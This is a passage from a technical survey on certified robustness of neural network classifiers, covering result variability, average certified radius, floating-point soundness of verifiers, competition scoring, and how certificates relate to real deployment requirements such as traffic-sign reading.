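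They also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. Each paper's largest improvement was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, less than the 28.9-point standard deviation of their own MNIST networks at a radius of 0.007. They concluded that such improvements are probably unconvincing.

That conclusion goes too far, because Le and Cao trained their networks without certified training. The average MNIST network had proofs for 81.6% of images at a radius of 0.006 and for 22.3% at 0.008. Between those radii, a difference of 0.001 in how far the proofs reach (a quarter of one step in pixel value) changes the certified share by about 30 points. With certified training, results vary much less between runs. De Palma's confidence intervals correspond to standard deviations of about half a point or less, so a gain of several points over a similar method would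 be well outside that variation. AD-CERT's average gain of 0.37 points is too small to be well outside it, and Melis and colleagues give no repeated runs for it.

Choosing the seed with the most proofs is risky without checking it on new images. Le and Cao split their 100 test images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the Mars images, it was as low as 0.311. The individual proofs remain valid however the network was chosen, but its certified accuracy on the images used to choose it overestimates what to expect on others.

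### Average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often summarise a network's robustness by its average certified radius. This is the mean over all test images, counting images that the network misclassifies or abstains on as zero. The measure avoids choosing an arbitrary radius, but it can give a worse network a higher score.

A network can have a high average certified radius even if it gives no guarantee for most images. Suppose network A certifies every image up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while network B certifies 30% of images up to 1.9 and gives no guarantee for the other 70%. B has the higher average, 0.57 against 0.5. Under randomized smoothing, even a classifier that always returns the same class can score well. On ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, and noise never changes its prediction. With 100,000 noise samples and an error probability of 0.001,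 each correctly classified image gets a radius of 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the average over all images is 0.38σ. At σ = 2 this is 0.76, which is higher than the average for A or B.

The same gain in probability also adds more to the certified radius when an image is already easy to classify. At σ = 0.5, raising the leading class's probability from 99% to 99.5% adds 0.125 to the radius, while raising it from 60% to 60.5% adds 0.0065, about a nineteenth as much. A training method can therefore increase the average certified radius by neglecting difficult images and making the classifier slightly more confident on easy ones. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, alongside clean accuracy, makes this problem visible.

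### Whether the gap is fundamental

Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification are compatible in principle. They observe that in standard datasets, images with different labels are more than 2ε apart at the usual radii. Balls of radius ε around these images therefore do not overlap, so some classifier is both correct and locally robust on all of them. Well-known theoretical results showing a trade-off between accuracy and robustness assume that images with different labels can be arbitrarily close, or even identical.

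Leino extends the argument to certification. For any data separated in this way, there is a function whose margin divided by its Lipschitz constant equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. With two classes, the function can return that distance as its margin. The distance never changes faster than the input does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and this simple certificate is exact. NP-completeness doesn't rule this out, because it concerns arbitrary networks and training can aim for one that is easy to certify.

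These statements concern what exists, and training may not find it. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a ReLU network needs more capacity to approximate Leino's function than to be robust but not easy to certify. They also concede that training with an incomplete verifier may restrict the network too much, as interval bounds do.

Separation between the images in a dataset also does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same within each ball. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images altered by 8/255 show something else, so some loss of accuracy at that radius may be unavoidable. But this limit applies equally to empirical and certified robustness, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

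The experimental evidence is mixed. Mangal and colleagues point to rapid progress in Lipschitz networks for ℓ2, where certified accuracy on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 rose by more than half within a few years. In ℓ∞ at 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has barely improved, and distillation did not raise it significantly. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. Because SortNet does better, these limitations would apply to the ReLU architecture rather than to certification in general. De Palma proposes distilling robust teachers into Lipschitz networks like SortNet but leaves the experiment to future work.

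## Proofs about real numbers and networks that run in floating point

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers, with exact arithmetic. Networks and most verifiers run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. A certificate for a deployed network therefore requires both a sound algorithm and a sound verifier program, meaning one in which neither rounding nor a bug can lead to a false proof about the real-number network. The property must also hold for the deployed network, whose outputs differ slightly from those of the real-number network.

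### Two sums that depend on the computer

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision (32 bits), a common format for networks, has 24 significant digits, and double precision (64 bits) has 53. Single precision can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that it can store only the even ones. It rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, so the sum

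2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* uses this sum and a similar one, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which is 0 in double precision. If the computer subtracts before adding the 1, the answer is 1.

Every neuron computes a sum, often with thousands of terms, and rounding can change the result. A proof that holds for a verifier's double-precision calculation can therefore fail for a network running in single precision. Two computers using the same precision can also produce different results, because the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and even the batch size (the number of images processed at once).

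Rounding can invalidate a correct proof even on the small network,

m(x) = 2·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 1.

Its true ℓ1 radius at (2, 0) is 1.75. A certificate for a radius smaller by 2⁻²³, or about 0.00000012, is correct in real arithmetic, because the margin is at least 0.00000048 throughout the ball. The margin is lowest at (2, −1.75 + 2⁻²³). A single-precision program rounds the first ReLU's input there to 2.25 and the second's to 5.5, so it computes a margin of 4.5 − 5.5 + 1 = 0, a tie between A and B. This can happen only because the certified radius is so close to the true one. At a radius of 1.74, the margin is at least 0.04, far more than any rounding error in this network.

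### False proofs in 2020 and 2021

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) produced such failures on trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer program to the commercial solver Gurobi. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then made tiny random changes near the worst point of the ball. This gave them images inside the certified ball that the running network misclassified.

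Jia and Rinard repeated the search for adversarial images with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Each implementation needed its own images because the rounding errors differed. They also made CROWN give wrong results, but to do so they had to choose the network's architecture and weights themselves.

In the MIPVerify experiments, both the solver and the network rounded their results, so either could cause a false proof. In 2021, Zombori and co-workers focused on the solver, exploiting numerical errors in its mixed-integer optimisation. *No Soundness in the Real World* later tested their network on several verifiers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation in some form, produced false proofs for it, but DeepPoly, DeepZ and the double-precision versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN did not.

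### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier can avoid errors from its own rounding and still give wrong bounds for the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-number network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It calls a verifier practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce, whatever order of operations its environment uses.

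Interval methods can achieve theoretical soundness by rounding outward, with the lower end of each interval rounded down and the upper end rounded up. If a verifier computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in double precision, every step is exact and it gets [1, 1], which contains the true answer, 1. But a network that adds the same terms in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier also uses the network's order, outward rounding widens the intermediate result to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and the final one to [0, 2], which contains both answers.

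The paper proves that outward-rounded intervals contain the real-number result regardless of the order in which the verifier adds the terms. They are also practically sound if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding rules. If the network may use any order, the verifier can get a valid lower bound by adding in the order that gives the lowest result, but some other orders give intervals that exclude possible outputs. Adding the terms from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the lowest result, and the paper conjectures that finding the order that does is NP-hard in general. These limits also apply to the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly and to zonotopes, because all these methods reduce to forms of interval arithmetic for a sum of constants.

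To test verifiers, the team built networks that classify correctly in some computing environments and wrongly in others, depending on the precision or the order of additions. On one graphics processor, one of these networks was 0.11% accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received them in batches of ten.

The team ran eight verifiers on these networks, using 100 MNIST images. All eight missed the failure that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of additions, but all detected the easiest of those three. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected the remaining failure, while MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN missed it. The paper attributes the successes to luck, since these tools may use wider intervals or happen to add in a different order.

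The precision result is the more worrying one because single and double precision are both in common use. The failure that the verifiers missed in the hardest order-dependent network is possible in principle, but the network classified correctly in all eight environments the team tried.

### Honest rounding and hostile networks

These experiments show that certificates can fail, but they used inputs or networks chosen to cause failures. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also tested certificates on ordinary images and networks. The certificates came from a Lipschitz-based certifier by Tobler and co-workers, which has a formal proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

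A global Lipschitz constant usually underestimates robustness, but Murray found that this margin does not always absorb rounding errors. A search found 30 counterexamples for each of three single-precision networks, though only at ℓ2 radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. When the same networks ran in half precision (16 bits), the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009. The smallest possible change to a stored colour value is 0.0039, which is within that range, so half-precision errors can matter for real images.

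Murray also ran a search at the radii that people normally certify, considering only test images and altered versions with whole-number pixel values. The search covered the original networks and versions whose weights an adversary had altered to enlarge the rounding errors. The table gives the number of certified test images for which the search found a counterexample.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Original network | Altered network |
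|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

Test accuracy does not reveal the problem. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. The search can miss counterexamples, so there may be more than it found.

Rounding is a small problem for an honestly trained network in single precision. It affects the certified radius around the sixth or seventh decimal place, whereas entering the radius in the wrong units can shrink it to a quarter of its intended size. An operator can reduce the risk further by accepting a proof only if the lower bound on the margin is well above zero. Half precision needs more care because its rounding errors are thousands of times larger.

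An attacker who can choose inputs but not the network gains little. They can look for inputs that the verifier barely certifies, as Jia and Rinard did, but the certified radius will usually be only very slightly too large.

An adversary who supplies the network can make the rounding errors larger than any fixed safety margin. Jia and Rinard give the example of someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. Besides a proof about real numbers, that user needs a bound on the rounding errors, calculated from the supplied weights.

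### Bugs and counterexamples that fail on replay

Verifiers can also report false proofs because of programming errors. VNN-COMP detects some of these proofs when one tool's counterexample contradicts another tool's proof. In 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once without numerical tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples in the regular track.

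| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance raised the error counts because the organisers accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more claimed proofs. For each tool, the rise in errors equals the fall in accepted proofs. NeuralSAT's accepted proofs, for example, fell from 1,382 to 1,370, and its errors rose from 5 to 17.

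These extra errors do not prove that the verifiers were wrong, because a property that holds exactly may fail once a tolerance is allowed, as Ladner and colleagues explain. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly inside the perturbation set, and the organisers computed the output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. A counterexample whose output missed the required condition by up to 10⁻⁴ still earned full points, but could not count against another tool's proof. Using fixed software makes the results reproducible, but the software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on numerical details.

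The counts without tolerance don't measure unsoundness either, because they include missing counterexample files and most of the errors come from SobolBox, which doesn't claim to be sound. They may also miss a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on problems whose answers are known in advance. Its 26 networks contain 206 planted counterexamples and were trained so that ordinary attacks would miss them. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these problems, the proof must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had no recorded errors in the 2025 competition, so a clean competition record is only limited evidence that a verifier is free of bugs.

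The 2025 competition included a problem set based on *SoundnessBench*, in which every problem has a counterexample. Another set consists of networks built from 100 logic formulas, only half of which have a solution, so it can also expose false claims of a counterexample. Such tests can reveal bugs, but passing them does not prove that there are none.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also save a proof that a separate program can check. Marabou's proof is a tree of cases, with a short calculation for each case that rules out a counterexample.

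The small network at (2, 0) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.9 shows what such a record contains. Within the ball, x₁ ≥ 1.1 and x₂ ≥ −0.9. The first ReLU's input is at least 1.3, so it is always active and only the second ReLU needs two cases. If the second ReLU is active, the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1. Multiplying the two inequalities by 3 and 4 and adding them proves the margin is at least 3.3 − 3.6 + 1 = 0.7. If the second ReLU is inactive, the margin is 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, and the multipliers 4 and 2 give at least 4.4 − 1.8 + 1 = 3.6.

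The record therefore contains the two cases, the multipliers for each, and the reason the first ReLU is active. The checker needs only multiplication and addition, which it can do exactly, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it made rounding errors.

These records can be very large for realistic problems. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 problems, and together those proofs contained more than 1.46 million final cases. Proof production also supports only some of Marabou's features and does not support its parallel mode. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

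Another option is to prove the certifier itself correct, as Tobler and co-workers did. This is practical for Lipschitz certification because the check is a short calculation, but it would be much harder for a large branch-and-bound program. Murray used Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, for the theory of a new certifier. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped write the proofs. Since Rocq checks the steps, a person has to audit only the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements. For the experiments, Murray ran separate Python code that has no formal proof, so a bug there could still produce a false certificate.

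Checked proofs and verified certifiers make the verifier's answer trustworthy, but they cover the network's own rounding only if the theorem includes it. Murray's theorem includes this rounding, but the one by Tobler and co-workers does not.

### Adding the network's rounding to the bound

Including the network's rounding in a Lipschitz certificate is harder than using a slightly larger constant. A network that runs in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant L of the real-number network and bounds the rounding separately. The certificate holds if, for every rival class,

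computed margin at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the ball. The proof needs E₁ to get from the computed margin at x to the real one, L to get from there to the real margin at any other point in the ball, and E₂ to get from that to the computed margin at the same point.

Each layer can multiply the rounding error it receives by about its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of its inputs. The method also checks that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the floating-point format.

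For the small network at (2, 0) and an ℓ2 radius near 1.4, the formulas give E₁ ≈ 0.0000042 and E₂ ≈ 0.0000072 in single precision. With L = 5, the certified radius shrinks by about 0.0000023 in single precision and about 0.019 in half precision.

These error bounds hold for any order of additions, so the method also handles the order problem raised in *No Soundness in the Real World*, if the precision is known. The Rocq proof covers only addition from one end of the sum to the other, and Murray relies on a textbook result for other orders. The theory excludes functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which introduce rounding of their own. It would also need to be extended for convolution methods such as Winograd's, which rearranges the calculation to save time and has larger rounding errors.

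The bounds are useful only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the largest relative rounding error, is well below 1. For a fully connected layer that takes a CIFAR-10 image as input, this product is 0.0002 in single precision but 1.5 in half precision.

In single precision, the correction eliminated few certificates on most of the networks Murray tested. It eliminated more on CIFAR-10, but replacing part of the worst-case estimate with double-precision runs of the same network recovered most of them. For comparison, the published version of GPUPoly, a part of the verifier ERAN that also allows for rounding, certified almost nothing in single precision on four of five image networks. The way a verifier accounts for rounding can therefore affect its results far more than the actual rounding errors do.

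### Fixed-point networks and number types

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the order problem because it stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, and adding whole numbers gives the same answer in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks, which use such numbers, as one way to eliminate floating-point errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* also describes fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to achieve soundness in practice, because its rounding error has a known limit.

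However, quantising a network changes it much more than ordinary rounding does. If an 8-bit format stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −127 to 127, rounding can shift a weight by up to 0.4% of the largest weight. Storing a weight in single precision shifts it by at most 0.000006% of its own value. A certificate for the original network therefore does not carry over to the quantised one. The verifier has to analyse the quantised network or bound the difference between the two.

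The query language VNN-LIB 2.0 supports both approaches. A query can declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, so a verifier can compare a network with its quantised version. The query must also state each network's number type, such as float32 for single precision. Roy and colleagues added the type "real" for verifiers that ignore rounding. Anyone who uses it accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs in floating point. The earlier query for the small network used this type.

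Even when a network is declared as float32, a verifier still lacks a complete definition of its arithmetic, because that definition has to come from the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics. A working group started writing formal semantics for part of ONNX in 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that the group had not announced a release date by 2026.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing has an advantage here because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including a program that rounds. Rounding inside the base network therefore does not affect the certificate, provided certification and use rely on the same program and settings.

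The radius formula assumes true Gaussian noise, which can turn any pixel value into any other, but floating-point noise cannot. For example, a noisy pixel near 0.2 in single precision can be any multiple of 2⁻²⁶ if the original pixel was 0. If the original was 0.5, the noise was about −0.3, where single precision has only multiples of 2⁻²⁵, so the sum is also a multiple of 2⁻²⁵. The last bit can therefore reveal information about the original pixel that true Gaussian noise would have hidden. An ordinary network is unlikely to use this information, but a maliciously designed one could.

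One correction is to round each noisy pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/255, the spacing of pixel values in image files, allowing multiples below 0 and above 1. The theorem still applies because the rounding counts as part of the base classifier. The original pixel is already a multiple of 1/255, so the program can draw the noise as a whole number of steps of that size and add it exactly. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 127.5 steps, so the rounding barely changes the image.

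The corrected certificate covers only images whose pixels have these stored values. The program must also draw each whole number with the right probability, or reduce p_A, the probability of the leading class, by a bound on the sampling error. It must then round the final radius down.

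## From a certificate to a requirement

A requirement describes a system in use, whereas a certificate describes a network's answers near one list of numbers. Take a car that reads traffic signs with a camera and a neural network. Its requirement might be that camera noise, a sticker, a slightly turned sign or light fog never makes the car misread a sign. Certificates for the network support this requirement only if six premises hold:

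1. The perturbation set contains every change that the requirement names.
2. The certified norm, radius and units cover that set.
3. The certified model is the one in use.
4. The certified test inputs represent the inputs in operation.
5. The certified class is correct.
6. Any probability of error fits the risk budget, which is the failure rate the operator accepts.

### Noise, stickers, rotation and fog

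Suppose the network receives 64 × 64 colour images, which have 12,288 colour values between 0 and 1. Noise that changes each value by up to 8 grey levels corresponds to an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, so the perturbation set matches the requirement exactly. The table compares this noise with three other changes, including fog, which blends every pixel with white so that a value x becomes (1 − t)x + t, where t is the fog's density.

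| Change | Largest ℓ∞ size | Largest ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 8 grey levels | 0.031 | 3.5 |
| A 64-pixel edge between black and white moves by one pixel | 1 | 13.9 |
| An 8 × 8 sticker | 1 | 13.9 |
| Fog with a density of 0.3 | 0.3 | 33.3 |

When the edge moves, every pixel it crosses turns from black to white, an ℓ∞ change of 1. A person would hardly notice, but an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every image. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large, because a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within that distance of every image. No network can therefore be robust at that radius around both a stop sign and a speed limit sign and still tell them apart.

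Rotation also moves edges. A 5° rotation about the image's centre shifts the midpoints of its sides by about 2.8 pixels. ℓ2 balls are no better suited to these changes, since the largest radius in the LipNeXt results was 1.

Nobody can list every change that may happen on a road, so no proof can support a requirement to withstand "anything harmless". A developer can still describe particular changes mathematically, prove robustness to those, and rely on tests for the rest. The developer then has to build the perturbation set from the change itself instead of from a norm.

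### Certificates for patches, geometric change and text

An 8 × 8 sticker at a known position defines a box of inputs in which the 192 colour values under the sticker may take any value from 0 to 1 and all the others stay fixed. A proof for this box covers every pattern on the sticker and every smaller sticker inside the same square. If the position is unknown, the verifier must check one box for each of the 57 × 57 = 3,249 positions.

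A voting classifier can cover all sticker positions. It classifies the image 64 times, each time using only a vertical band 4 pixels wide, and returns the most frequent answer. The bands start at successive columns and wrap around the edge. A sticker 8 pixels wide can touch at most 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 of them. If every touched band switches its vote from class A to class B, A's lead falls by 22. A vote of 44 to 20, a lead of 24, is therefore a certificate, and it requires no random sampling. As in randomized smoothing, the certificate applies only to the voting classifier. The narrow bands also show little of the sign, which can reduce accuracy on signs without stickers.

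Geometric changes alter thousands of pixels but depend on only a few numbers, such as an angle or a distance. If a sign moves by whole pixels, up to three horizontally and three vertically, there are only 49 possible images once the developer decides how to fill the border. The developer can prove whether the network handles these shifts correctly by running it on all 49.

Moving an image by a fraction of a pixel requires interpolation, which computes each new value from neighbouring pixels. When a straight edge moves by a fraction t of a pixel, simple interpolation gives each pixel it crosses the value t. A verifier can let these pixels range independently from 0 to 1, but the resulting box also contains jagged edges that no movement produces. Dividing the movement into 16 steps gives 16 smaller boxes, in each of which the edge pixels vary by just under ±8/255. For rotation, the verifier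 similarly divides the angle into small ranges, finds the lowest and highest value of every pixel in each range, and certifies the resulting boxes.

Smoothing can also add random noise to the image's movement instead of its pixels. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels and a leading class whose probability is at least 99%, the earlier formula gives a radius of 4.65 pixels. The movement has only two unknowns, so the barrier for large images does not arise. But the formula assumes that moving an image by 1.3 pixels and then by 0.4 gives the same result as moving it once by 1.7. Interpolating twice blurs the image more than interpolating once, so the certificate must also account for interpolation error.

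The fog formula in the table has one unknown, t. For a given image, it is linear in t, so a developer can place it in front of the network as an extra layer and verify the network over the range of t. Real fog thickens with distance and scatters light, and no verifier can establish how well the formula describes these effects.

Words are discrete, so a requirement for text can list permitted replacements instead of limiting the size of a change. If each word of a ten-word sentence has four synonyms, the sentence has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. Language networks represent each word by a list of numbers, called its embedding. A verifier can put a box around the five embeddings for each position and cover all the versions in a single problem. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, so the proof may fail even if the network handles every version correctly. The value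 of a proof also depends on how well the synonyms were chosen.

### Requirements turned into input sets

Three problem sets from the verification competition start from practical requirements. Kaulen and colleagues print the proposers' descriptions, so readers can see what is lost when each requirement is translated into a verification problem.

MetaRoom concerns an indoor robot that must recognise 20 kinds of object when its camera moves slightly. Its proposers used a dense three-dimensional scan of the room to compute what the camera would see from nearby positions. They recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values over the whole movement, and the verifier receives a box with these limits.

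The box lets each of the 5,376 values vary independently, although one movement changes them all together. It therefore contains many images that no camera position could produce, and the network must classify those correctly as well. The movements are also tiny, for example 10⁻⁵ metres along one axis or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees of rotation. A hundredth of a millimetre is far less than a robot's camera moves in use. To cover a shift of up to one centimetre in either direction with boxes of this size, a verifier would have to solve 1,000 problems per image. If the camera could also turn by up to one degree, it would have to solve 4 million.

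The distribution-shift problems use a learned description of the change. A generative network takes an MNIST digit and a short code and produces a sheared (slanted) version of the digit. The proposers joined this network to a classifier, fixed the digit and let the code vary in a small region around a typical value. The combined network has 792 inputs, but 784 are the pixels of the fixed digit, so only eight appear to vary. This method keeps the pixels linked, which the MetaRoom boxes do not. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator never learned a certain kind of slant, the certificate does not cover it, and only a comparison with real slanted digits can reveal the omission.

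safeNLP starts from two requirements for chatbots: to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and to recognise medical questions to which a careless answer could do harm. The proposers altered each relevant sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They converted all the versions to embeddings and took the smallest box around them, in 30 dimensions. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier assigns the whole box to the relevant class.

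The box contains some points that correspond to no sentence and others that may belong to sentences with a different meaning. It may also exclude rephrasings that the language model did not generate. The proof does not cover the large model that computes the embeddings. Adversarial training used the same kind of boxes, so the share of proven boxes may be higher than it would be for new sentences.

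### From a readable specification to a query

Even for a simple set such as pixel noise, converting between norms or entering the radius in the wrong units can make a certificate cover less than the user intended. Certifying a larger radius than necessary would compensate for some of these errors, but fewer images could be certified. A better solution is to write the requirement in its own units and let a program derive the limits.

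*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how their tool, Vehicle, translates requirements into VNN-LIB queries. A query can refer only to the network's inputs and outputs, whereas a requirement usually concerns other quantities, such as pixel values before standardisation. This mismatch is called the embedding gap. Vehicle lets the user write a logical formula with the requirement's own variables, then solves equations to eliminate those variables.

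Suppose a red value of 0.5 may change by d, where d lies between −8/255 and 8/255. The network receives the standardised value

z = (0.5 + d − 0.491)/0.247.

The user states the limits on d. Vehicle's compiler solves the equation for d, which gives d = 0.247z − 0.009, and substitutes this into the limits, so the query restricts z to between −0.091 and 0.163. The user's formula must hold for every d, but a verifier searches for a counterexample. Vehicle therefore has the verifier check whether some d changes the class, and reports the formula as true if none does.

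Two earlier tools, DNNV and CAISAR, limit how much a formula can transform its variables before they enter a network, so in general they cannot include standardisation. Vehicle also allows several networks in one formula. On the specifications that Daggitt and colleagues tested, its compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

The perturbations Vehicle can handle depend on the equations it can solve. With a linear equation solver, it can handle the fog formula, because a pixel that was black in the clear image has exactly the value t in fog. The other pixels must then match the same t, which adds thousands of equations to the query. A verifier that reduces these conditions to a box would lose the link between the pixels, as in MetaRoom. Rotation by an unknown angle is not linear and would need a more powerful solver.

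Vehicle also cannot mix "for every" and "there is" in a nested formula, so it could not express, for example, that for every fog density there is a camera exposure at which the car recognises the sign correctly. No compiler can detect that the user has written the wrong requirement, but a traffic-sign engineer can check a formula in grey levels much more easily than 24,576 limits on standardised values.

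### The certified model and the model in use

A deployed system crops, resizes and standardises the camera image before passing it to the network, which runs in rounded arithmetic and may be quantised. Rounding in single precision usually needs only a small correction, but a quantised network needs its own proof.

Resizing can also enlarge the noise. Noise of up to 8 grey levels stays within 8 if each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, but bicubic resizing, a common method that keeps edges sharp, gives some old pixels negative weights. For a new pixel halfway between old ones in both directions, the absolute weights in one common version add up to 1.56, so noise of 8 levels can grow to 12.5. A certificate for 8/255 at the network's input would then not cover noise of 8 grey levels at the camera. Since resizing is linear, the developer can include it in the verified network.

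Daggitt and colleagues point out that people who merge several networks into one file for verification no longer verify the file they deploy. The same problem arises when a fog layer or an image generator is added in front of a classifier. The developer can address it by checking that the layers the two files share have identical weights and perform the same operations.

Networks also change after certification. If a manufacturer retrains its sign reader on new images, the old certificates don't cover the new version, even if its accuracy is the same. The manufacturer can repeat the proofs after every update, store a cryptographic fingerprint of the verified file, and have the car check its network file against that fingerprint before loading it.

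### From test images to the road

Suppose the manufacturer finishes the network and then draws 10,000 images at random from those its cars record. The network classifies 9,000 of them correctly and a verifier certifies those 9,000. The standard error of this share is

√(0.9 · 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003.

Subtracting 1.645 standard errors, the usual factor for a one-sided 95% limit, gives 0.9 − 0.005 = 0.895. The manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that at least about 89.5% of all images from the same source would pass the test. The claim is much weaker with few images. The competition's traffic-sign problems use three images per network, and if a verifier proved all three robust at some radius, the lower limit would be only 37%.

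The calculation holds only if the cars continue to encounter the same distribution of images. Kaulen and colleagues report that a network trained on German traffic signs correctly classifies 96.45% of German test images, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison leaves out signs with no German equivalent. Certified accuracy on the Chinese signs therefore cannot exceed 81.5%, even if it is higher on the German ones.

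Smaller differences matter too. If the 10,000 images all show daylight and a fifth of the signs in operation appear at night, the test supports a share of only 0.8 × 89.5% = 71.6%. More daylight images would not help. The manufacturer has to sample the conditions in which the cars drive and watch for changes in those conditions.

The car can certify each image as it arrives instead of relying on test images for robustness. Mangal and colleagues distinguish this use from certified training and from certified accuracy on a test set. The network answers only if certification succeeds, and otherwise abstains. Every answer it gives is locally robust, wherever the image comes from. Test images are still needed to estimate how often the network will abstain.

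This is practical for a Lipschitz network, but much less so for branch and bound or randomized smoothing. The car also needs a safe response when the network abstains, such as keeping to the lower of two possible speed limits.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certified answer can be wrong, and on the road the car has no labels to check it against. Suppose the verifier also certifies 200 of the images that the network misclassifies, for a total of 9,200 certificates. If the car accepts only certified answers, 2.2% of the answers it accepts (200 of 9,200) will be wrong even without an attack.

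Cullen and colleagues argue against current certificates mainly because a certificate does not show whether someone has altered the input. For example, the small network predicts A at (2, 0). If an attacker moves the input to (0.5, −1.5), the network predicts B, and a verifier can validly certify B, the answer the attacker wanted, for any ℓ∞ radius below 0.5 around the new point.

This attack succeeded because the attacker moved the input by 1.5, three times the certified radius. If the attacker can change the input by at most ε, a certificate of radius ε at the received input guarantees that any attack left the answer unchanged, because the original input lies inside the certified ball and so has the same class. Cullen and colleagues accept that this guarantee holds against an attacker with such a limit. The certificate does not show that the original answer was correct, which depends on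 the model's ordinary accuracy.

An attacker with the same limit may still be able to make the network abstain. To prevent this, the original image must be robust up to 2ε, because the received image can be up to ε away and must itself be robust up to ε. For a Lipschitz network, a certificate of radius 2ε at the original image is enough. Other verifiers may fail to prove robustness at the received image, even with that certificate at the original.

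### The dispute over ℓp certificates

Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates may harm security. The phrase "certified defence" suggests general protection, so a company may drop other precautions. It may remain exposed to rotated images, to backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone planted during training) and to theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues write that today's guarantees may offer more "security theater" than security. They add that an attacker who knows the certified radius can avoid searching within it, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access.

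Treating a small certified radius as a warning sign is only a rule of thumb without theoretical support, though they find it tempting because adversarial examples tend to lie near decision boundaries. In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on at present.

Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp certification while conceding that its model of the attacker is wrong, since real attackers need not stay inside a ball and few can choose every pixel value. They call ℓp robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They argue that because nobody can formally define which images mean the same to a person, protection against small numerical changes is the foundation for anything broader. They also expect wider benefits, because a network that ignores meaningless changes is more likely to rely on the features people use, and there is some evidence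 that more robust vision networks make larger systems provably safer.

Their other main argument is that later attacks defeated a long sequence of defences, whereas a proof rules out any successful attack on a given network within a given perturbation set. They acknowledge that companies deploy vulnerable networks anyway and have not widely adopted certified ones.

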